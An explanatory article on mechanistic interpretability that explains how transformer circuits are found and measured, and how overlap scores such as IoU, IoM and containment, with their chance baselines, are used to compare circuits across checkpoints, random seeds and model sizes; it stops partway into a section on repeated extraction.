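# Comparing and matching circuits across checkpoints and differently sized models

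## What a circuit is, and why its parts have no fixed counterparts in another model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that by itself largely reproduces the network's behaviour on one task, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. They have described circuits for a range of simple language tasks, usually in one model at the end of its training. But developers train models further, retrain them from scratch and build larger ones, so a circuit found in one model is more useful if it also exists in the others. To check whether it does, researchers have to decide which part of one model corresponds to which part of another, and the architecture of language models makes that difficult.

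### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It keeps one running vector for each token position, and together these vectors make up the residual stream. Every later part of the model reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. Because the parts only add to the stream, the output of an early part can reach any later part directly. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last token position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

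Attention heads and MLP blocks read from and write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens (its attention pattern), then writes a transformed mixture of what the stream holds at those tokens. Its query and key matrices set the weights, and its value and output matrices set what it writes. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately, passing the vector through a wide layer of neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Researchers usually label a head by its layer and then its index within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

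### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example of a circuit, for a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The paper measures performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

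Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first and write a signal that the name has repeated. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that name-mover heads pay to "John". The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Induction heads also produce the repetition signal. In other text, they continue repeated sequences by raising the probability of B after A B … A, and they depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers to do so.

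Formally, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The nodes of the full graph are the model's attention heads and MLP blocks (some researchers use single neurons or learned features), and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

To check that a proposed circuit is enough for the task, researchers ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of the performance remains. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. They instead used the component's average activation over prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated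 names, which preserves grammatical information but removes information about which name repeats. Hanna and colleagues ablate edges, replacing each edge's value with the one it carries on a corrupted prompt, a near-copy of the original with a different answer.

The share of performance left after ablation is the circuit's faithfulness. With everything but the 26 heads ablated, GPT-2 small's logit difference fell by 0.46, which leaves 87% of 3.56. (The figure covers attention heads only. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running.) Hanna and colleagues put the quantity on a common scale for different tasks:

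$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here *m* is the circuit's score on the task, *b* is the whole model's score on the clean prompts and *b′* is its score on the corrupted ones. The result is 1 for a circuit that matches the model's clean score and 0 for one that only matches its corrupted score.

The choice of corrupted prompt can affect both a circuit's score and which circuit the search finds. Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a new name such as "Sally", which leaves both candidates about equally likely, so *b′* is near zero. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, changed it to "Mary", which reverses the preference and makes *b′* negative. If the reversal is exact, a circuit with no preference between the names scores 0 on the formula with the first corruption and 0.5 with the second. Zhang,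 Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, point out that different corruptions of the same task can also lead to systematically different circuits. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same corruption for both, or some of the difference will come from the prompts.

A highly faithful circuit can still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. If a model had two identical circuits, each sufficient for the task, either one would be perfectly faithful but would leave out half of the machinery. So if a head appears in one model's circuit and no similar head appears in another's, the second model may still contain such a head, idle or redundant.

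### Finding the edges

The direct way to score an edge is activation patching: replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, rerun the model, and record the change. With tens of thousands of edges and many checkpoints this is too slow, so most comparative work relies on edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. Its predecessor, EAP, estimates the effect from a gradient. For an edge from node *u* to node *v*, it multiplies the difference between *u*'s corrupted and clean outputs by the slope of the loss with respect to *v*'s input, which gives every edge a score from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate fails where the loss happens to be flat at the clean input but changes further along: the slope is zero, and so is the score, however much the edge matters. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over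 *m* points on the straight line between the corrupted input *z′* and the clean input *z*:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

They found *m* = 5 sufficient. A search then collects edges with large absolute scores until the circuit reaches a chosen level of faithfulness.

These scores are still approximations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits, measured by logit difference, levelled off at about 0.6, while that of circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error in single-gradient estimates to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature at the patched component hardly predicted the error. This complicates comparisons between models, because two models could have much the same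 component but differ downstream, which would make the estimate more accurate in one than in the other.

Path patching tests something narrower, whether one component affects another along a direct connection. Suppose the sender is head *h* and the receiver is the query input of a name mover. The researcher first records all activations on the original prompt and on a second prompt with random names. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, giving *h* its output from the second prompt and every other head its original output, while the MLP blocks recompute as normal. This run produces the value the receiver would get if only *h* had changed. In a final run on the original prompt, the researcher sets the receiver to that value and lets everything after it recompute. If the logit difference falls, the connection from *h* to the receiver matters. Keeping the other heads fixed isolates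 this connection because it prevents *h* from affecting the receiver through a third head.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards through GPT-2 small in this way. They patched connections into the logits to identify heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, then patched connections into the name movers' queries to identify 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-inhibition heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by rewriting the graph so that each path has its own copy of the input. A claim about paths can express more than a list of important heads, because the list doesn't show whether a later head uses an earlier one's result.

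### Checkpoints, seeds and sizes

Comparing circuits means something different depending on which two models a researcher puts side by side.

Circuits are easiest to compare, at least in principle, between two checkpoints of one training run. Training adjusts each head's weights in place, so head 4.6 at an early checkpoint and head 4.6 at a late one occupy the same position in the same network, and a researcher can ask whether both circuits contain it. But the head's function may change. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters from an open family with many saved checkpoints. Its head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Towards the end of the run, head 5.9 lost its role as a successor head (one that promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday") just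 as head 11.0 took on more of that role. A researcher who matches heads by index would count such a handover as a change in the circuit even if the overall computation stays the same. They could also miss a real change when a head stays in the circuit but does something new there.

With two seeds, meaning two models of the same architecture that began training from different random weights, even the slots lose their meaning. The output of an attention layer is a sum over its heads:

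$$\text{Attn}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} A_i(X)\,X\,W_{V,i}\,W_{O,i}$$

where *A<sub>i</sub>* is the attention pattern of head *i* and the two *W* matrices are its value and output weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use this to show that reordering the heads of a layer, each with all its weights, leaves the layer's output exactly as it was. Swap heads 9.6 and 9.1 in GPT-2 small and the model gives identical answers to every prompt, but the name mover now sits at 9.1, and a comparison by index would report that one head had left the IOI circuit and another had joined it. Twelve heads have 479,001,600 possible orders in each layer, and ordinary training has no reason to prefer any of them. Finding a role at the same index in two seeds would be a coincidence.

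Li and Shen list other changes to a transformer's weights, besides reordering heads, that leave its outputs the same: reordering the neurons inside an MLP block, multiplying a head's query weights by an invertible matrix and undoing this in its key weights, and, once the normalisation layers are in a suitable form, rotating the entire residual stream. The rotation matters for any method that compares directions in activation space. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of models up to Pythia-70m, concludes that the feature directions learned from two seeds match only after one set is rotated. None of these changes alters attention patterns, because the patterns are weights between tokens and both models can be given the same tokens.

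Networks trained from different seeds can differ in more than the order of their parts. Permutation symmetry means that some differences cannot matter, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest are small. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for each head's closest counterpart in other seeds and usually found it in the same layer. For heads in the middle of the network, though, the best match was quite often in a neighbouring layer, which reordering heads within a layer cannot produce.

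Models of different sizes can't be matched completely one-to-one, because they have different numbers of components. Li and Subramani (2026) report in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks and Qwen3 4B has 1,188. At least 954 components of the larger model therefore have no counterpart in a one-to-one map. Some heads may still have clear counterparts, but one head in a small model may also correspond to several in a large one that share its work, and a method that allows only one-to-one pairs will miss this. Layers are also hard to match. The fourth layer of a six-layer model could correspond to the fourth layer of a twelve-layer model if absolute depth matters, or to the eighth if relative depth does.

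### Five ways for circuits to correspond

If a component's index in one model doesn't identify its counterpart in another, a claim that two models have "the same circuit" needs another basis. In neuroscience, no two brains match cell for cell, and researchers classify cells by properties such as function and connections. Drawing on this approach, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which circuits might correspond.

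| Respect | What has to agree | A claim of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the components do | Both models have heads that copy the remaining name |
| Position | The layer, or the relative depth | The heads lie about halfway through both models |
| Development | The point in training at which they appear | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Relation | How they interact with other components | The heads depend on previous-token heads in both |
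| Configuration | Their geometry in weight or activation space | The heads' weights occupy the same region in both |

Two circuits can match in one respect and differ in another. In the Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues found IOI circuits with name movers and S-inhibition heads at every size. The larger models' circuits also contain duplicate-token heads, but Pythia-160m's does not. These circuits match in function, since each completes the sentence with the right name, but they differ in relation, since the smallest model's S-inhibition heads lack an input that their counterparts have. Trott found that heads attending to the previous token also arise at nearly the same point in training across Pythia seeds, but not reliably in the same layer.

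Trott treats function as the minimal standard, and as probably the only respect in which two circuits must agree to count as implementing the same function. Agreement in the other respects adds confidence and detail. How strict this standard is depends on how finely one describes the function. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plainer account of the idea, Trott's example of functional agreement is that knocking out each circuit changes the two models' behaviour in similar ways. By that test, a model that detected the repeated name with duplicate-token heads would match one that relied on induction heads alone. Someone who wants to know whether an explanation of the first model carries over to the second would probably want the relations to agree too.

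Configuration is the least explored of the five. Induction heads do well on the other four, but Trott knew of no study that had tested them on configuration. The symmetries explain part of the difficulty, because a rotation can move a head's weights to another region of weight space without changing anything the model does. A claim about configuration therefore means little until someone has aligned the two models.

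A more recent study of models of computer code, *What, Where, and How* (2026), found a similar split using different evidence. The same programming concepts had circuitry in both of the models it compared, but the models processed those concepts at different depths, and the circuits built up differently from layer to layer. Because the study covered only two models, which differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, it could not determine which of these caused the differences.

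## Overlap scores for nodes and edges

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to treat each one as a set of parts and count how many parts the sets share. Nobody has to interpret what any head does, and a program can repeat the count for hundreds of checkpoints. The method assumes that component labels match between the models, which is reasonable only for checkpoints of one training run. Even then, the score depends on the formula, the size of the circuits and the kinds of parts they contain.

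### The basic scores on a small example

Let *A* and *B* be the sets of nodes, or of edges, in two circuits. Three scores are in common use:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad \text{IoM} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)} \qquad \text{containment of } A \text{ in } B = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is another name for Jaccard similarity. Intersection over minimum (IoM) divides the size of the overlap by the size of the smaller circuit.

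Suppose a model has four layers of four heads each and no MLP blocks. At an early checkpoint, its circuit for some task is the chain 0.1 → 2.3 → 3.0 → output. Head 0.1 detects a repeated name, 2.3 carries that signal to the end of the sentence, and 3.0 copies the answer. At a late checkpoint, the circuit has the same three stages and 0.1 still detects the repetition, but 2.2 now carries the signal and passes it to both 3.0 and 3.1, which share the copying.

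The early circuit has three heads and the late one has four. Of the five heads that appear in either circuit, two (0.1 and 3.0) appear in both. The early circuit has three edges and the late one has five (0.1 → 2.2, 2.2 → 3.0, 2.2 → 3.1, 3.0 → output and 3.1 → output). Of the seven edges that appear in either circuit, only 3.0 → output appears in both.

| Score | Nodes | Edges | What it rewards |
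|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 2/5 | 1/7 | Similar content and similar size |
| IoM | 2/3 | 1/3 | The smaller circuit lying inside the larger |
| Containment of early in late | 2/3 | 1/3 | Survival of the early parts |
| Containment of late in early | 1/2 | 1/5 | Few new parts in the late circuit |

So the same pair of circuits scores from 0.14 to 0.67, depending on the measure. Edge scores are lower because replacing one head changes every edge that touches it. Swapping 2.3 for 2.2 by itself removes two of the early circuit's three edges. Relabelling the heads by stage would turn both circuits into the same chain and make every score 1. Counting the output as a node would also raise the node IoU, from 2/5 to 3/6, because every circuit contains the output by definition.

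Each part that only one circuit contains lowers the Jaccard similarity. Parts found only in the larger circuit don't lower IoM, so it is useful for checking whether an early circuit survives inside a later, bigger one. But IoM is easy to maximize, because the whole model contains every circuit and so has an IoM of 1 with each. Containment can change when the two circuits are swapped, while Jaccard similarity and IoM stay the same.

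Li and Subramani use containment to measure how consistent a circuit is across prompts. For each of 1,000 prompts, they select the highest-scoring 10% of a model's components. The task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of the prompts, and containment is the average share of a single prompt's selected components that are in this circuit. Overlap scores can depend heavily on the type of component. With heads and MLP blocks as the components and EAP-IG as the scoring method, median containment over models and tasks was 88.6%, but with individual MLP neurons it was 3.9%.

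### What two random circuits would score

Two circuits chosen at random share some parts by luck. Suppose a model has *N* parts and each circuit keeps any given part with probability *p*, independently of the other circuit. A part is in both circuits with probability *p*², and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which equals 2*p* − *p*². Dividing the expected intersection by the expected union gives

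$$\text{expected IoU} \approx \frac{p^2 N}{(2p - p^2)N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The result is approximate because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages, but the difference is small with hundreds of parts. Circuits that each keep 5% of the parts score about 0.03 by chance. This baseline rises to 0.05 at 10%, 0.18 at 30%, and 0.33 at 50%. If the circuits keep different fractions *p* and *q*, the baseline is *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*).

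The baseline for containment is simpler, because a random circuit that covers a fraction *q* of the model will contain, on average, a fraction *q* of any other circuit. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, checked this on GPT-2 with circuits made of individual weights. Random 5% masks overlapped with the extracted circuits by almost exactly 5%. The extracted 5% circuits for different datasets, which covered grammar, factual categories and safety-related attitudes, overlapped with each other by 13% to 18%. For circuits of equal size, a containment of *c* corresponds to an IoU of *c*/(2 − *c*), so these overlaps amount to an IoU of 0.07 to 0.10, about three times the chance baseline of 0.03.

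IoM has the same baseline as containment in the larger circuit, so a large circuit can inflate it badly. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) extracted neuron-level circuits for ten string-editing operations from one small transformer. The largest circuit, for an operation that swaps the order of two strings, kept 39% of the activations. A random smaller circuit would have an IoM of about 0.39 with it.

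For a particular pair of circuits, Hanna and colleagues use an exact test in place of an average. If one circuit has *n* nodes, the other has *K*, and the model has *N*, the probability that they share exactly *k* nodes by chance follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Adding up the probabilities for *k* and every larger value gives the chance of an overlap at least as big as the one observed. In the 16-head example, *n* = 3, *K* = 4 and *k* = 2, so the sum is 76/560, or about 14%. In so small a model, a researcher could not rule out chance, even though a node IoU of 2/5 sounds like substantial agreement.

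This test assumes that every part was equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Circuits for many tasks use certain layers heavily, so two unrelated circuits may both draw most of their heads from the same few layers. A stricter baseline keeps the number of circuit heads in each layer fixed and randomizes only which heads are chosen within it. In the example, the circuits have a one-in-four chance of matching in layer 0, one in four in layer 2 and one in two in layer 3, so the probability of sharing at least two heads rises from 14% to 25%. Shuffling within layers is also a fair model of how head labels change when a model is trained with a second seed.

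A component's type can matter much more than its layer. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of its components under EAP-IG, the circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, typically around 22 of the 26. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 share at least 18, for an IoU of at least 0.69, and random draws would average about 0.73. The formula *p*/(2 − *p*) predicts only 0.05. Between circuits for different tasks, the measured overlaps in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. A preference for MLP blocks over heads could produce most of this overlap by itself, so exceeding the 0.05 baseline is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

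### Circuit size and model size

Circuit size affects the score even without randomness. If one circuit has *a* parts and the other has *b*, with *a* smaller than *b*, the IoU cannot exceed *a*/*b*, which it reaches when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) ran into this limit in a study of how four language models detect errors in simple sums. It extracted one circuit for errors in the equation ("5 + 8 = 16") and another for errors in the final answer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B the circuits had 245 and 53 edges, with 49 in common, giving an IoU of 0.20 and an IoM of 0.92. The IoU could not have exceeded 0.22 for circuits of these sizes, so its low value is almost entirely due to the difference in size.

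| Model | IoU | IoM | Faithfulness of the shared edges alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.92 | 79–83% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.30 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 0.75 | 74% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.80 | 0.91 | 72–73% |

The two scores rank the models differently. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has the least similar pair of circuits by IoU and the most similar by IoM. Bertolazzi and colleagues also ran each model with only the shared edges intact, which gives a way to judge between the scores. The 49 shared edges in Qwen-2.5-1.5B preserved about four-fifths of the behaviour on both kinds of error, which supports the higher score, IoM. But the maths-tuned Qwen model has almost the same IoM, and its 20 shared edges preserved less than half of the behaviour.

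Some of the size difference may also come from the thresholds the researchers chose. They extracted a circuit for each of eight sentence templates and then combined them. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the 245-edge circuit contains the edges found for at least five templates, while the 53-edge circuit contains only those found for all eight. They chose each threshold to balance size against faithfulness, which is sensible for describing one circuit but means that the two circuits being compared were filtered differently.

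The same thing can happen between checkpoints even when the filter stays fixed. Li and Subramani applied their method to ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 272 heads and MLP blocks, and required a component to appear for at least 95% of prompts. In the first 32 billion tokens of training, the components that passed covered 44% to 67% of each prompt's selection, depending on the task. For addition, they covered 7% to 19% over most of the remaining run. Each prompt's selection has about 27 components, so the addition circuit shrank from at least 12 components to five or fewer. Even if the early circuit had contained all the late components, the IoU could not have been much above 0.4. For Boolean logic, the circuit was empty at one late checkpoint. The IoU of two empty circuits is 0/0, and the researchers left such pairs out of their averages. A falling overlap curve could mean that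 the model moved its computation to other heads, or only that the selected components came to vary more between prompts. Smoothing the curve with a moving average, as some studies of training do, would not separate the two explanations, but plotting circuit size next to it would help.

Index overlap is meaningless between models of different sizes. Mondorf and colleagues write each circuit as a list of *N* zeros and ones, one entry per part of the model, and define IoU and IoM on two such lists "over the same node space". GPT-2 small has 144 heads and GPT-2 Medium has 384, so the lists have different lengths and their entries do not correspond. A program that compares labels will still return a number, since both models have a head called 9.6. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium,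 with all the types of head known from GPT-2 small. But its most important name movers include 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5, none of which exists in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers.

### Ranked and weighted overlap

Comparing rankings avoids the problem of unequal circuit sizes. The researcher sorts the parts of each model by their scores, takes the top *k* from each list, and divides the number in common by *k*. Both sets now have the same size, so this top-*k* overlap equals IoM and containment in either direction, and its chance baseline is *k*/*N*. But the same *k* has to suit both models. If a circuit has three heads at one checkpoint and twelve at another, *k* = 12 includes nine heads that barely matter at the first checkpoint, while *k* = 3 leaves out most of the circuit at the second.

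The choice of *k* can decide which of two rankings looks better. Hanna and colleagues compared the edge rankings from EAP and EAP-IG with the ranking from activation patching, the slow method that both approximate. Across all the edges of GPT-2 small, EAP's ranking had the higher Kendall correlation (which counts the pairs of edges that two rankings put in the same order) with activation patching's. Yet EAP-IG generally found more faithful circuits. The two results differ because most edges are irrelevant to any one task, and their order dominates the correlation. Among the top 50 or so edges, EAP-IG's ranking overlapped more with activation patching's.

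Ranked overlap still gives the first edge in the list the same weight as the fiftieth. A score-weighted version of Jaccard similarity avoids this. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* be the absolute scores of part *i* in the two circuits, scaled so that each circuit's scores sum to 1, with 0 for a part that is absent:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

When all scores are equal and the circuits have the same size, the weighted overlap equals ordinary IoU. In the 16-head example, suppose that each circuit's layer-2 head contributes little. The early scores are 0.4 for head 0.1, 0.1 for head 2.3 and 0.5 for head 3.0, and the late scores are 0.4 for head 0.1, 0.1 for head 2.2, 0.4 for head 3.0 and 0.1 for head 3.1. The minima sum to 0.8 and the maxima to 1.2, so the weighted overlap is 0.67, compared with 0.4 unweighted. With the same sets of heads, the weighted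 overlap would be 0.08 if the layer-2 head had 0.8 of the total score in each circuit, head 0.1 had 0.1 in both, and the layer-3 heads divided the remaining 0.1.

Hanna and colleagues argued in 2024 for a measure of this kind. They suggested a weighted graph edit distance, which would add up the edits needed to turn one circuit into the other and give more weight to edits of important edges. They pointed out that nobody can compute this distance for published circuits unless the edge scores are published too. Weighting also carries over any error in the scores, and absolute values hide their sign, so a head that promotes the right answer at one checkpoint and suppresses it at the next could count as a perfect match.

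Building a circuit usually involves more than selecting the top-ranked edges. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues delete any node that has no incoming or no outgoing edge left, since it could not pass on information from the prompt. On subject–verb agreement (continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is"), this pruning removed everything from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. Two lists of selected edges can therefore overlap well even when pruning leaves one of the circuits empty.

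### Overlap and shared mechanism

Researchers care about overlap mostly as a sign that two circuits work in the same way. Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the standard test of that link, comparing circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. Three tasks were variants of Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a span of years, a price range or a number sequence with a larger number. Another task was to name the country of a given capital, and another was the reverse. For each task, the researchers took the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness. They then ran every circuit on every other task and measured how much of the model's performance it preserved. They reasoned that if the model solves two tasks with the same mechanism, each task's circuit should work for the other.

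This cross-task faithfulness correlated with overlap, at 0.86 for node IoU and 0.83 for edge IoU. A straight line fitted to node overlap explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap didn't improve the fit. All pairs of tasks had a node IoU of about 0.25 or more. Two random circuits would have an IoU of 0.25 if each touched 40% of the nodes, and a circuit with a few hundred edges can easily touch that many in a model with only 156 heads and MLP blocks. Most pairs had an edge IoU between 0.05 and 0.15. Related pairs scored noticeably higher on both measures, with the Greater-Than variants at 0.6 or higher on nodes and around 0.4 on edges.

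But the strong correlation comes largely from the extremes. Circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits succeed. At intermediate levels, overlap predicted little. The circuits for capitals and hypernyms (naming a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds) had a node IoU of 0.58. The hypernym circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernyms. Two of the Greater-Than variants had nearly the same overlap, 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other's task.

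A symmetric score cannot predict two different values for the same pair of circuits, so Hanna and colleagues also tried containment. It reflected the fact that the hypernym circuit, by far the largest, covered many of the others. But it overstated the similarity of other pairs, including hypernyms and Greater-Than, whose circuits did not perform each other's tasks.

Even for a single task, a circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still fail. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the IOI circuit found by hand had 0% faithfulness. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had 51%. One missing edge may be enough to cause such a failure. On the subject–verb task, at around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped with the activation-patching circuit more than EAP-IG's did, yet it performed poorly while the other two performed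 well. This was probably because it lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. An overlap score gives that edge the same weight as any other, although without it the rest of the circuit does not get the input it needs.

Results for neurons in the string-editing model are similar. Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. Mondorf and colleagues found higher values, 0.36 to 0.42, among the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving the first symbol to the end. These operations are plausibly related, but their circuits did worse on each other's tasks than several pairs with lower overlap. Overlap predicted shared function most clearly for the copy circuit, which was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others. The circuit for repeating a string twice could copy with 90% accuracy when run alone.

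Cross-task faithfulness can also overstate how much machinery two tasks share when their correct outputs are mostly the same. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swapping task across whole output strings, but 0.01 at the two ends of the string, the only positions where the correct outputs for copying and swapping differ.

For two checkpoints of one model, the equivalent test would be to keep only the early circuit's edges in the late model and measure how well it does the task. Unlike overlap, this would catch a missing edge that matters, but it would still depend on the labels. In the 16-head example, the late model would be left with head 2.3, which no longer carries the signal, and would fail even though all three stages survive under other labels.

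### Comparing with other tasks' circuits

High overlap can also arise because both circuits contain parts that the model needs for almost everything. This possibility affects how to interpret the best-known case of overlap between tasks, in which Merullo and colleagues compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and Colored Objects. Colored Objects prompts list three objects with their colours and ask for the colour of one. They kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of path patching and reported that the circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Four heads belonged only to IOI and three only to Colored Objects, so the 32 is the union of the two circuits and the 78% is a Jaccard similarity. The IoM would be 25/28, or 89%. They concluded that the model solves both tasks with largely the same algorithm, which detects a repetition, uses it to decide which item to copy, and copies that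 item.

Besides counting shared heads, the researchers used path patching to find what those heads did in each task. They wrote in a footnote that they had no exact solution to the problem of quantifying overlap. The inhibition heads, which are part of the IOI circuit but not the Colored Objects circuit, were active on Colored Objects but spread their signal over all the colours, which did not help. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does in IOI, accuracy on Colored Objects rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. A set comparison records such heads only as a difference between the circuits, although the mechanism is present and works once it gets a better signal.

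Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task requires. Their own study tests the distinction with six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ablate the circuit for task *A* and record the drop in accuracy on *A*, then ablate the other tasks' circuits one at a time and record the drop on *A* each time. The difference between the first drop and the average of the others is the specificity gap:

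$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Here Δ with subscript *A* and superscript *B* is the loss of accuracy on *A* from ablating *B*'s circuit, and *T* is the set of tasks. If circuits were specific to their tasks, the gap would be large. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, it averaged 0.7 percentage points, so ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. With relevance patching, another fast attribution method, the average was 5.4 points, nearly all of it from the two Gemma models. The gaps were much larger for circuits of MLP neurons, at 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with relevance patching.

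Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except between two halves of the same science benchmark. The 0.56 is more than twice the 0.23 that Li and Subramani measured between the circuits that the two attribution methods found for the *same* task. By this measure, the choice of method affects a component circuit more than the choice of task does. Ties between equal scores and repeated extractions add further variation.

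MLP blocks account for much of this overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they are inactive. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as digits in addition and names in IOI. The tasks do seem to share that head, but its function is too general to show that addition and IOI have an algorithm in common.

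The gap is near zero partly because the circuits were so large. At the 10% setting, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and the circuits in the Gemma models included all but a handful of blocks. Removing that much of the network would hurt almost any task. When circuits contained only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. Addition was also the exception when pairs of circuits were divided into shared and exclusive parts. Ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive parts hurt other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. So the result counts against large component circuits in particular, which also have the highest overlap scores.

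A comparison of checkpoints can include the same kind of control with little extra work. A researcher can report the overlap between the IOI circuits at two checkpoints alongside the overlap between the IOI circuit at one and the addition circuit at the other. If the first is 0.60 and the second is 0.56, the shared components are mostly ones the model uses for every task, and the 0.60 is little evidence that the model still does IOI the same way. Scoring heads and MLP blocks separately would make the control more informative, because a few dozen MLP blocks that enter nearly every circuit can keep a combined score high even when all the heads have changed.

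## How much two circuits from the same model differ

Two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint usually differ in some of their edges if the extractions use different samples of prompts, or the same prompts with different random seeds in the search. A difference between two checkpoints means little unless it exceeds this variation. Suppose the IOI circuits at two checkpoints have an edge IoU of 0.45. If two extractions from a single checkpoint also have an IoU of about 0.45, the comparison gives no reason to think that training changed the circuit.

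### Repeated extraction as a baseline

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers took the words from four frequency bands in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They drew three samples of words for each of five Pythia models in each of the five conditions, and extracted one circuit per sample, 75 in total. They extracted the circuits with ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes an edge if replacing its value with the corrupted one changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold.

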